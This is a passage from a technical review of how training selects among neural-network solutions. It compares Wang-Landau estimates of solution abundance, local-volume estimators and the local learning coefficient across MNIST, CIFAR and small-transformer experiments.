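| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
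| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

*Test accuracy in percent: most common value among perfect fits / full-batch training / small-batch training.*

Training beat random sampling in every case, but by less as the training set grew. The average lead of full-batch training fell from 26.8 percentage points with 30 images to 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. But from 300 to 600 images, the lead of full-batch training grew for the deeper network on MNIST, from 8.3 points to 12.6, and the lead of small-batch training grew slightly in three of the six cases. These reversals may be noise, because accuracy often varied by several points between training runs.

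The trend also depends on how one measures the lead. Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, random solutions of the base network made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch training with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

A smaller gap in accuracy between trained networks and the peak of the density doesn't necessarily mean that trained networks are becoming more typical solutions. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak became sharper with more data in every case. Near the peak, $\log g$ falls roughly in proportion to the curvature times the square of the distance from the peak. If the gap halves while the curvature quadruples, trained networks are just as rare among the solutions as before. The densities can't be used to check whether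 this happens, because in 15 of the 18 cases the average accuracy of full-batch training lies more than 10 points above the peak, outside the band that the walks covered.

### Continuous weights and the high-entropy advantage

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, got nearly the opposite result with continuous weights. They treat a network as a set of atoms, with each weight as a coordinate and the training loss as the energy. Entropy is then the logarithm of the volume of weight space at a given loss and test accuracy.

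For their smallest networks they used the Wang-Landau walk, changing one weight at a time. A larger network needs a full calculation of its outputs for every such change, so they switched to *molecular dynamics*. This method gives the weights velocities and moves them all together under forces calculated from the gradient, while the Wang-Landau penalty pushes the network away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has visited often. Forces require quantities that change smoothly, and accuracy jumps whenever a label changes. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced it with

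$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-5\,\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the output for the correct label minus the highest output for any other. This is close to 1 for a clearly correct answer and close to 0 for a clearly wrong one. After the early part of a run, the smoothed accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the true one.

The reference distribution was uniform over a box, with each weight between $-2/\sqrt{W}$ and $2/\sqrt{W}$ for a network of width $W$. Yang and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the box made no qualitative difference.

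Typical solutions for a network with 362 weights on 250 MNIST images had a test accuracy of about 76% at a training loss of 0.04. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent to the same loss averaged 68%. Yang and colleagues call this difference the *high-entropy advantage*. They also found it on spirals of coloured points, house prices, and photographs of deer and frogs. When the task was to predict a property of polymers, typical solutions were only slightly better than trained ones or about equal. An earlier paper, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), reported that typical solutions for spirals had very high test accuracy, which rose with the depth of the network.

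As a check, Yang and colleagues ran ordinary molecular dynamics on the MNIST network at a low temperature, without the Wang-Landau penalty. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 76%. It also rose over time across the moments when the loss was between 0.04 and 0.041, so the falling loss can't explain the whole improvement.

The advantage shrank as networks became wider. In a regression task with 250 training points, it was clear at a width of 30 and had disappeared at 1,000, where the network has just over a million weights. The comparison in this task was with Adam, since stochastic gradient descent did much worse. Three of the other tasks showed a similar trend. The advantage may therefore not extend to image classifiers, which are usually far larger than the networks in which typical solutions did best.

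Pakman and colleagues suggest that dataset size reconciles these findings with those of Peleg and Hein, who found that trained networks beat random solutions with up to 32 training images. On this account, random solutions do badly when data are scarce and catch up as data become plentiful. But Yang and colleagues didn't use especially large datasets. Their first spiral task had 40 training points, and their MNIST task had fewer images than Pakman and colleagues' middle-sized training sets, on which random solutions trailed full-batch training by 8 to 17 points.

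Network size is at least as plausible an explanation, since the MNIST networks differ in size by a factor of more than 200 and Yang and colleagues found that width matters. The two groups also used different kinds of weights and compared different solutions. Yang and colleagues matched trained and typical networks at the same loss, while Pakman and colleagues counted every network with no training errors, whatever its loss. Changing these factors one at a time on the same images could separate their effects.

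If training picked solutions in proportion to their volume, trained and typical solutions would have about the same test accuracy. Both sets of results count against this idea, although they point in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues support the volume hypothesis insofar as they find that good solutions fill most of the low-loss space, but in most of their experiments the trained networks were still worse than a random choice from that space.

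Equal test accuracy wouldn't prove that trained and typical solutions work the same way. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared the two on modular arithmetic. When the networks also had to memorise noisy data, the typical, high-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, dropped to about 75%.

### Recording the cue instead of the test accuracy

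The acceptance rule works for any quantity that we can calculate from a network, and *Replica-exchange Wang-Landau sampling* (2014) notes that the density can cover several quantities at once. To measure abundance, we can replace test accuracy with the share of conflict examples that the network answers by a given cue. For colour and shape, let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be these shares. With $n$ training images and a cut-off $c$ for "uses colour", the abundance of colour is

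$$A_{\text{colour}} = \frac{\sum_{C_1 \ge c} g(n, C_1, C_2)}{\sum_{\text{all}} g(n, C_1, C_2)}$$

We need both shares because a network with three or more labels can give an answer that matches neither cue. The unknown overall scale of $g$ cancels out.

Colour solutions and shape solutions lie at opposite ends of the range, so the walk must cover everything between them, and the narrow band that Pakman and colleagues used would not work here. With 30 conflict images, the two shares can form 496 pairs. Combined with six levels of training accuracy, this gives 2,976 cells, about five times as many as Pakman and colleagues used. If every route between the two groups of solutions passes through networks with more than five training errors, the walk also needs more levels of training accuracy. Otherwise the walkers stay in separate regions, and we can't put their estimates on the same scale.

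Separate counts for each cue avoid this difficulty. We label the whole table of colours and shapes by colour, run a walk over training accuracy alone, and estimate how many weight settings get every image right. Then we do the same with the shape labels, and once more with only the diagonal images. If $\mu$ is the share of all settings that get every image right, then

$$A_{\text{colour}} = \frac{\mu(\text{whole table, labelled by colour})}{\mu(\text{diagonal})}$$

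and likewise for shape. Each walk covers the full range of accuracy, so with $N$ binary weights its counts must add up to $2^N$. Mele and colleagues fixed the scale of their densities in this way. With ten images for each of the nine combinations, the two whole-table walks have 91 levels each and the diagonal walk has 31, which makes 213 levels in place of 2,976 cells. The price is a strict cut-off, since a network counts only if it answers every conflict example by the cue. All other solutions end up in one remainder, whether they mix the cues or use something else.

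The dependence on dataset size that Pakman and colleagues found need not apply to either measurement. More diagonal images may bring random solutions closer to trained ones in test accuracy, but they leave the ratio of pure colour to pure shape solutions unchanged. If a tenth of these solutions use shape but training always produces one that uses colour, extra diagonal images will not remove that difference.

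### Cost and checks

At every step, Pakman and colleagues had to test the network on 10,000 test images as well as the training set. Each walker took about 1.5 million steps an hour. The twelve runs with 300 or 600 training images took between 412 million and 969 million steps per walker, or 11 to 27 days each, and about 5,000 hours in total.

If the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of cells, the joint walk over two cues would lengthen an 11-day run to about eight weeks. It could take longer, because the time a random walk needs to cross a range grows faster than the range itself. It could also take less time, because each step needs only a few hundred images when the conflict examples replace the test set. Separate counts should take much less computation, though perfect fits can still be hard to reach. It would make sense to try separate counts first on a small fully connected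 network.

A flat histogram is weak evidence that the estimate is right. The penalties push the walk away from levels it has just visited, which flattens the histogram even while $g$ is wrong. *Optimal Modification Factor and Convergence of the Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2008) concludes that flatness is not a good indicator of convergence.

The shrinking updates can also lock in an error. *Understanding and Improving the Wang-Landau Algorithm* proves convergence, but assumes enough steps between records to make them independent. *On the non-convergence of the Wang-Landau algorithms with multiple random walkers* (2016) argues that the algorithm doesn't converge to the exact density if the updates shrink exponentially, as they do when $\log f$ halves each time. The updates $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$ add up to only 2, so if each round has a limited number of visits, later rounds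 may be unable to undo a large early mistake. By the time $\log f$ reaches $2^{-17}$, correcting an error of 1 in $\log g$ takes about 131,000 extra visits to the affected level.

*Fast Algorithm to Calculate Density of States* instead makes the late updates proportional to $1/t$, where $t$ is the running time. The sum of these updates grows without limit, so the walk can still correct old errors. The error falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so a run four times as long has half the error. Pakman and colleagues used the halving rule and show the variation between runs with four repeats for the deeper network on 30 MNIST images.

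Repeated runs to measure cues should start from different kinds of solutions, because a histogram can be flat even if the walk has never entered some large region of weight space. If half the walkers start from networks trained on colour labels and half from networks trained on shape labels, both halves should arrive at the same abundance. In the joint walk, one can also count how often a walker travels from colour solutions to shape solutions and back. An estimate based on one or two such trips is not very reliable. For several walkers sharing a window, *Monte Carlo methods for massively parallel computers* (2017) describes testing each walker's histogram for flatness separately and averaging their estimates before the update factor shrinks. Comparing the estimates before averaging them would show how far they disagree.

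The acceptable error depends on how much the two counts differ. If the counts for colour and shape are each off by 0.5 in $\log \mu$, in opposite directions, their ratio is wrong by a factor of 2.7. This would hardly matter if colour had 10,000 times as many solutions as shape, but it could reverse a ratio of two to one.

One way to test the walk is to compare its estimate with an exact count in a small network. A network with 20 binary weights has 1,048,576 settings, so a computer can check them all. In larger fully connected networks, symmetry provides a test. If the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the pixels doesn't change how often random networks produce each kind of answer. So two cues that consist of the same patterns, one in the left half of the image and the other in the right, must have equal abundance, and any difference between their estimates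 is error.

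## Measuring the volume around one trained network

A Wang-Landau walk takes days even for a small binary network, because it has to explore a large part of the weight space. Measuring how far one trained network's weights can move before its behaviour changes takes much less computation. Scherlis and Belrose did this for a language model with 31 million weights. The result is a local volume, the size of a single region, so it can't give a cue's abundance on its own. It could still show whether the region around a typical colour solution is larger than the region around a typical shape solution.

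The method grew out of research on flat and sharp minima. A minimum is flat if the weights can change noticeably without raising the loss much, and sharp if small changes raise it a lot. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that networks at flat minima make fewer errors on new data. Huang and colleagues give an intuitive reason. A small change in the weights shifts the boundary between the classes, and if the boundary is close to many training examples, the shift puts some of them on the wrong side. A flat minimum therefore usually has a boundary that is far from the examples.

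### The star-shaped region

To measure the volume, we need a trained network, a quantity to track, such as the training loss, and a cut-off for that quantity. Starting from the trained network, we move the weights in a straight line along a random direction and record the distance at which the quantity reaches the cut-off. We can find this distance by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Repeating this in every direction would trace out a *star domain*, a region that contains the whole straight line from the starting network to any of its points.

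If $r(u)$ is the distance to the boundary in direction $u$, the volume in $n$ dimensions is

$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[r(u)^n\right]$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and the average is over all directions. In a plane, for example, suppose the boundary is 1 unit away in half the directions and 3 units away in the other half. The average of $r^2$ is 5, so the area is $5\pi$. In practice, researchers average over a few hundred or a few thousand random directions.

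### Why the estimate is usually too small

A few hundred directions are plenty in a plane, but they can miss almost all of the volume in a space with many dimensions. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 axes of length 1 and 500 of length 100, measured from the centre. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of those lengths.

The distance to the boundary in a given direction satisfies

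$$\frac{1}{r(u)^2} = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}$$

where $R_i$ is the length of axis $i$ and $u_i$ is the direction's component along it. A random direction has about half of its squared length in the short axes and half in the long ones. The sum is therefore close to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.0001)$, which makes the typical measured radius 1.41. The short axes end the journey long before the long ones matter. An error from 10 to 1.41 may not sound disastrous, but raised to the 1,000th power it makes the volume too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

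The formula is still correct as an average over all directions. Nearly all of the ellipsoid's volume lies in directions where the boundary is about 71 units away, but only about one in $10^{850}$ random directions is like that. Sampling more directions hardly helps. The longest radius among 3,000 would be about 1.54, which recovers only about 30 of the missing 850 orders of magnitude.

Scherlis and Belrose showed that the same problem affects real networks, whose curvature varies greatly between directions. They also showed that the estimate is a very reliable lower bound, because the chance of overestimating the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$. In practice, the longest radius in the sample contributes nearly all of the estimate.

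A lower bound isn't enough to compare two networks, though. Suppose a second region in 1,000 dimensions is a ball of radius 2. The estimator gets the ball's volume right but underestimates the ellipsoid's so badly that the ball appears about 150 orders of magnitude larger, when the ellipsoid is really larger by about 700. The estimator could misrank colour and shape solutions in the same way if colour solutions had a few very long axes and shape solutions were more nearly round.

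### Better directions and a finite measure

*Preconditioning* reduces the error by choosing long directions more often and then correcting for that choice. In the ellipsoid, we could multiply each random direction's components along the short axes by 0.1 and those along the long axes by 10. These factors multiply to 1 over all 1,000 axes, so the stretching doesn't change volumes. If $v$ is the stretched direction and $|v|$ its length, the corrected estimate is

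$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r(v)}{|v|}\right)^n\right]$$

The ratio is now exactly 10 in every direction, so a single measurement gives the right volume.

For a real network, we don't know the axes. We could approximate them from the curvature of the loss, but a full table of curvatures for 31 million weights would have about $10^{15}$ entries. Scherlis and Belrose instead used the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam training method already keeps. On a network with 4,810 weights, this gave much larger estimates than plain random directions did. The larger estimates are more accurate, because the errors are nearly always underestimates. Surprisingly, the full table of curvatures, which they could calculate for a network this small, barely improved on plain random directions. They don't know how far even their best estimates fall short of the true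 volume.

*Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same weakness differently. At a fixed distance from a trained network, only a small set of directions may keep the loss low. The method therefore starts from a biased choice of directions and uses sequential Monte Carlo to move a population of samples towards the low-loss directions in stages. It estimates a *local entropy*, the logarithm of an average over parameter settings at that distance, in which low-loss settings count for more.

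Because plain volume can be infinite, Scherlis and Belrose weight the calculation along each direction by the density of the distribution that initialises the network. The local volume is then the probability that a freshly initialised network will lie in the region, so it depends on the region's position as well as its width. For a single weight drawn from a standard Gaussian, an interval of width 0.1 centred on 0 has a probability of 4.0%, while one centred on 3 has a probability of 0.044%. If networks needed unusually large weights to recognise shape, shape solutions would have smaller local volumes than colour solutions even if their regions were equally wide.

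### Poisoned networks

Huang and colleagues introduced the estimator to explain why training avoids solutions that do badly on new data. They produced such solutions by adding a "poison" term to the loss, which rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, a ResNet-18 trained normally reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both labelled every training image correctly.

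They then measured the volume of the region around each solution where the loss was below 0.1, using 3,000 random directions. The regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. They saw the same pattern on the swiss roll, a small task in which two classes of points form interleaved spirals.

The large number of dimensions exaggerates this gap. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which had 269,722 weights, a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume corresponds to a radius only about 9% longer. For the ellipsoid, the estimator's radius was off by a factor of seven. The comparison therefore depends on the assumption that the estimator's error is about equally large for normal and poisoned networks.

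In another experiment, Huang and colleagues arranged red and blue points in rings that a circle could separate. When the gap between the two inner rings was wide, trained networks consistently found the circle. When the gap was narrow, they found irregular boundaries that stayed far from most points but misclassified some. The circle was still a correct and simple rule, but it had become a sharp minimum because its boundary was so close to the points. If something similar holds for cues, making one cue's values harder to tell apart would shrink the regions around its solutions without making the cue less predictive.

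Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning experiment with a stricter definition of the region. They measured cost by the *KL divergence* from the original network's answers:

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the original network gives to label $y$, and $q(y)$ is the probability after the weights have moved. The average of $D$ over a set of inputs needs no correct labels and is always zero at the starting point. The cut-off for this average is 0.01 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the original network gives one of two labels a probability of 90%, the moved network reaches the cut-off when that probability falls to about 85%. The region therefore contains only networks that behave almost identically to the original, whereas a loss region contains any network that fits the data about as well.

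For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the probability of drawing such a network at random as

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^8}}$$

This is about one in 400 billion per weight when spread evenly over 31 million weights. The figure combines the width of the region, its distance from typical starting weights and any remaining underestimation, and doesn't show how much each contributes.

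For the poisoning test, Scherlis and Belrose trained versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network ended training with a smaller local volume than the unpoisoned one, as Huang and colleagues would have predicted, but for much of training its volume was larger. The order switched at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and the poison images also diverged strongly. They suggest that the poison at first only slowed learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger local volume. The local volume of Pythia 31M also fell throughout training.

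This complicates any comparison of cues. If we stopped a colour network and a shape network after the same number of steps, the shape network might have the larger region only because shape takes longer to learn. Stopping both at the same loss would reduce the problem, but networks with equal training loss can still differ in how confidently they classify the conflict examples.

### When better solutions have smaller regions

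Poisoning produces solutions that are both bad and sharp, which makes flatness look like a sign of quality. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Raymond Fan, Bryce Sandlund and Lin Myat Ko made sharp solutions that are better than the flat ones. They trained one network on a small dataset and others on larger datasets that included it. All the networks fitted the small dataset, so the researchers could measure the region around each using only that dataset's loss. They measured along 500 random directions, usually with a loss cut-off of 0.1.

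On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images averaged 67.5% test accuracy, against 97.7% for one trained on all 60,000. But when the regions around the two networks were measured using the loss on the 60 images, the better network's region was smaller. The same was true on CIFAR10, where test accuracy was 19.7% with 0.1% of the data and 52.8% with all of it. So the small dataset has solutions that generalise much better than the ones training on it finds. The volume hypothesis can explain this if training favours larger regions. In that case, more data helps because the networks in the large regions mislabel the new images, so those regions no longer count as solutions.

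The size of the regions that training found also followed a regular pattern on the image datasets, which included Fashion MNIST and the house numbers. As the number of training images $D$ grew, the longest measured radius shrank according to a power law:

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha}$$

For a fully connected network on MNIST, the exponent $\alpha$ was about −0.18, so a thousand times as much data shrank the radius to 28% of its original size. Because that network has about 235,000 weights, the estimated volume fell by roughly 129,000 orders of magnitude. For a convolutional network, $\alpha$ was only −0.085. The exponent depends on how the region is measured. Lowering the loss cut-off from 0.1 to 0.01 changed it to −0.26 for the fully connected network.

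The pattern broke down on two tasks, the swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. On these tasks, networks trained on the larger datasets sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on still more data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko suggest that these smaller regions may be more numerous. The differences were no larger than the variation between random starts, and on the swiss roll the choice of loss cut-off could change which region seemed larger.

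Modular arithmetic was another exception. Networks on this task can show *grokking*, in which test accuracy stays low long after the training loss has levelled off and then rises sharply. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, while test accuracy rose and the local volume shrank steadily. On MNIST, the extra training made little difference to test accuracy or local volume.

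These results don't contradict the many experiments in which flatter solutions do better. When the same researchers kept the dataset fixed and changed the training method, flatter solutions usually had higher test accuracy. Smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, both led to larger regions and better accuracy. Whether flatter solutions do better therefore depends on whether the solutions differ because of the training method or the data.

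A similar experiment could test cues. One could train a colour network and an orientation network on the whole table of cue combinations, as Scimeca and colleagues did, and then measure the region around each using only the diagonal images. If the colour network were instead trained only on the diagonal images, it might have the larger region because it had fewer kinds of image to fit, whatever cue it used. Adding diagonal images would not have the same effect as adding data on MNIST, though, because diagonal images never rule out colour solutions.

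### A negative result

EleutherAI, the research organisation with which Scherlis and Belrose published their method, also reported a test in which local volume predicted very little. The test began with untrained networks. *Neural Redshift* had found that random networks with more layers or larger weights compute more complex functions. If local volume measures simplicity, those networks should have smaller volumes.

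They tested one to five extra layers, five activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output), and weight scales spanning a tenfold range. They measured 100 random starts for each combination. Neither more layers nor larger weights led to smaller volumes.

They then trained networks on modular addition. Local volume generally fell during training, but it didn't predict which networks would learn the task well. Networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks grokked. Final volume wasn't clearly related to success either. They conclude that a single number is unlikely to capture what a network tends to learn.

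These experiments compared different kinds of network, and changing the depth or activation function changes the weight space itself. A comparison of colour and shape would keep the network fixed, as the poisoning experiments did, so the negative result is weaker evidence against such a comparison. But the result does weaken the inference that a solution with a large region is simple, and an explanation of cue preference by simplicity would rely on that inference.

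### From one region to a cue's abundance

Local volume can be the same for solutions that use different cues, as the earlier example of a classifier with two weights shows. Its solutions fill half of the plane, with 79.5% of them using cue 1 and 20.5% using cue 2. A straight line between any two points in a half-plane stays inside it. If we count any classifier that labels the training data correctly as part of the region, the region around every solution is therefore the whole half-plane. The local volume is then the same for both cues, even though almost four times as many solutions use cue 1.

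The measurement can distinguish between cues only if its cost function includes the conflict examples. If the region ends where a classifier stops answering the conflict example by the original cue, the regions are the two wedges, and their local volumes match the abundances exactly. A KL divergence cut-off of 0.01 nats would also separate the cues if the inputs included conflict examples, but each region would cover only a small patch of its wedge, containing classifiers with nearly the same confidence. The size of that patch would depend on the starting solution.

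Even a well-chosen measure of the volume around one trained deep network covers only one region of solutions among many. The total volume of a cue's solutions is the number of separate regions multiplied by their average volume. If a typical colour region were $10^{100}$ times larger than a typical shape region, but there were $10^{200}$ times as many shape regions, shape solutions would still have the larger total volume. We can rearrange the units in a layer of 256 in about $10^{507}$ ways without changing what the network computes, but this usually multiplies the number of colour and shape regions equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The number of regions that differ in other ways is unknown, and measuring one trained network gives no information about it. The measured region may also be unusually large, if training favours large regions.

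Rescaling the layers is a further difficulty. Doubling the weights and offsets that feed a layer of ReLU units and halving the weights that lead out of it doesn't change the network's function, but it stretches the region around the network in some directions and shrinks it in others. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* works through a network with two weights and finds that the two effects cancel, leaving the area unchanged, but leaves open whether this holds more generally. It doesn't hold for plain volume when the layers differ in size. If $p$ weights double and $q$ weights halve, the volume changes by a factor of

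$$2^{\,p-q}$$

In the fully connected MNIST network, the first hidden layer has 200,960 incoming weights and offsets and 32,768 outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and offsets and halving the outgoing weights multiplies the volume by about $10^{50{,}600}$. This factor is larger than the lower limit Huang and colleagues gave for the gap between good and bad solutions.

The usual remedy is *filter normalisation*, which *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2018) proposed for comparing plots of the loss. It scales each random direction to match the size of the weights in each part of the network, so doubling a layer's weights also doubles the steps in that layer. Fan, Sandlund and Ko used a version of it in most of their experiments. Without it, their main results on MNIST kept the same direction, but the power law's exponent halved to −0.086. The Gaussian measure avoids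 infinite volumes but is still affected by rescaling, since it gives different probabilities to the regions around rescaled copies of the same network.

Finally, a star domain leaves out any solution that only a curved low-loss path connects to the starting network. Only such paths connected the networks that Lubana and colleagues trained with and without a box cue, so the star domain around one excludes the other, even though both belong to the same connected set of solutions. This helps to keep the cues apart, but the star domain may also exclude many networks that use the same cue as the starting network. Lubana and colleagues argue that if there is a barrier between two networks, after allowing for rearranged units, they must rely on different features. But networks that rely on different features don't always have a barrier between them, as the cue-1 and cue-2 solutions in the two-weight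 example show.

### The local learning coefficient

One measure of a region doesn't depend on rescaling at all. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, looked at how quickly the volume around a minimum shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss, $\epsilon$, approaches zero. In the simplest case,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient* and $c$ is a constant. A low coefficient means that the volume shrinks slowly. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the coefficient is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, which stays at zero whenever either weight is zero, it is $\tfrac{1}{4}$, so halving the tolerance leaves 84% of the volume. Any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves $\lambda$ the same, which is why rescaling has no effect.

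The coefficient does this by leaving out $c$, and with it the size of the region. If the loss curves upwards in all 1,000 directions, $\lambda$ is 500, whatever the lengths of the axes. The ellipsoid with axes of 1 and 100 has the same coefficient as a ball of radius 1, although its volume is $10^{1000}$ times larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that a small coefficient implies that more of the nearby weight settings reach a similarly low loss. This is certain only when the tolerance is small enough. Suppose one region has volume $\epsilon^2$ and another has volume $10^{-6}\epsilon$. The second has the lower coefficient, but it is 10,000 times smaller at a tolerance of 0.01 and is larger only at tolerances below $10^{-6}$.

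Measuring $\lambda$ doesn't require finding a boundary. Lau and colleagues let the weights wander around the minimum under gradient descent with added noise, while a spring-like term pulls them back. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the minimum:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at the minimum}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, an average increase of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 460. The method was checked on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which theory gives the correct value. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR10, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the coefficient and raised test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero.

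When Scherlis and Belrose lowered the KL cut-off for Pythia 31M, the local volume shrank about as fast as it would if the loss curved upwards in every direction. That rate corresponds to the highest possible local learning coefficient, whereas studies of the coefficient itself report lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the discrepancy comes from either their use of KL divergence or the Gaussian measure, which cuts off the flat directions. Ranking networks by local volume may therefore give a different order from ranking them by the coefficient.

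For cues, the attraction of the coefficient lies in a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose two solutions have the same loss and we choose between their neighbourhoods by Bayesian inference, which weighs prior probability by fit. Ignoring terms that grow more slowly, the odds in favour of solution $A$ over solution $B$ are

$$n^{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}$$

With 1,000 training examples and a difference of 2 between the coefficients, the odds are about a million to one. This estimate leaves out some terms, including the constant $c$, which can still determine which way the odds go when $n$ is small. The formula also describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may or may not behave the same way.

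Nobody appears to have used the coefficient to compare colour and shape solutions in an image classifier. In the closest experiment, *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) trained small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. A network could fit the training data perfectly by checking that every bracket closes in the right order, or by checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The sequence ")(" is a conflict example, because the numbers are equal but the order is wrong.

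Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training sequence would change the coefficient of each rule's solution. The most influential sequences were easy to interpret, since they were almost correctly nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet then changed the training data to raise the coefficient of the rule they didn't want. When they retrained networks on the altered data, the share that learned each rule shifted in the predicted direction.

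They present this as further evidence that gradient descent favours the solutions that Bayesian inference would favour, but note that the correspondence remains a hypothesis. The evidence is indirect, because changing a sequence's weight also changes the gradient at every training step. A near-miss sequence might make one rule quicker to learn as well as change the shape of the loss around that rule's solution.

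## Testing whether training follows abundance

To test whether training picks solutions in proportion to their abundance, we can compare the probability that training ends with a given function to the probability that a randomly drawn solution computes that function, using the same network and data. If training does pick solutions in proportion to their abundance, the two probabilities are equal for every function.

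Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training finds a function with how abundant that function is among the solutions, and found that the two agreed closely. Their test images didn't put cues in conflict, though, so we can't tell from this result whether training follows abundance when a network could use either colour or shape.

### Comparing the probabilities function by function

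Let $S$ be the training set and $f$ a function that labels it correctly. The probability that a random solution computes $f$ is

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that weights drawn from the reference distribution compute $f$, and $P(S)$ is the probability that they fit the training set. The B stands for Bayesian, because Bayesian inference gives the same distribution if it starts from the reference distribution and rules out every network that makes a training error. The other probability, $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$, is the share of training runs that end with $f$ when the training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adding up $P_B$ over all the functions that use colour gives colour's abundance, and adding up $P_{SGD}$ over the same functions gives the preference for colour.

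Mingard and colleagues defined a function by a network's answers to a fixed set of test images, because nobody can list its answers to every possible image. In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones, and used 100 test images. Since each image can get one of two labels, there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, possible functions on the test set.

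They trained the network a million times from random starting weights, stopping each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors. They also drew a million samples from an approximation to $P_B$. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the random solutions 1.61%. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and the two probabilities of a common function usually differed by less than a factor of ten.

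Random solutions did slightly better than trained ones here, whereas Peleg and Hein found them much worse with 16 training images. The size of the training set probably explains part of the difference, since Mingard and colleagues found that the two probabilities agreed more closely when the training set grew from 1,000 images to 20,000.

### The Gaussian-process approximation

Guess and check is far too slow to find a million solutions for 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues avoided the search by using a property of very wide networks. When the weights of such a network are random, each output is a sum of many small random contributions, so the outputs on any fixed set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A distribution over functions with this property is called a *Gaussian process*. This description is exact only for infinitely wide layers, but earlier work had found it accurate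 for wide finite networks.

The design of the network determines how strongly its outputs on any two images are correlated. We can then calculate how the test outputs are distributed once we know the training outputs. If the training labels, written as +1 and −1, form the vector $y$, the test outputs have mean and covariance

$$m = K_*(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad C = K_{**} - K_*(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_*^{\top}$$

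Here $K$ holds the covariances among training images, $K_{**}$ those among test images, and $K_*$ those between the two groups. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma^2$ allows for small deviations from the labels. After doing this calculation once, a computer can draw as many sets of 100 test outputs as needed. The sign of each output determines its label.

This calculation differs slightly from the definition of abundance because it requires the training outputs to be close to +1 or −1, not just to have the correct sign. Suppose there is one training image and one test image, both outputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the training output is exactly +1, the test output has a 91% chance of being positive. If we know only that the training output is positive, the chance falls to about 80%. The trained networks stopped as soon as every sign was correct, so the comparison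 used a stricter condition for random solutions than for trained ones.

Mingard and colleagues also ran versions that required only correct labels. These used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and needed a further approximation to calculate $P_B$. The probabilities still agreed well, but less closely. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the approximation caused the weaker agreement. Requiring only correct labels could also have contributed.

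### Where the agreement weakens

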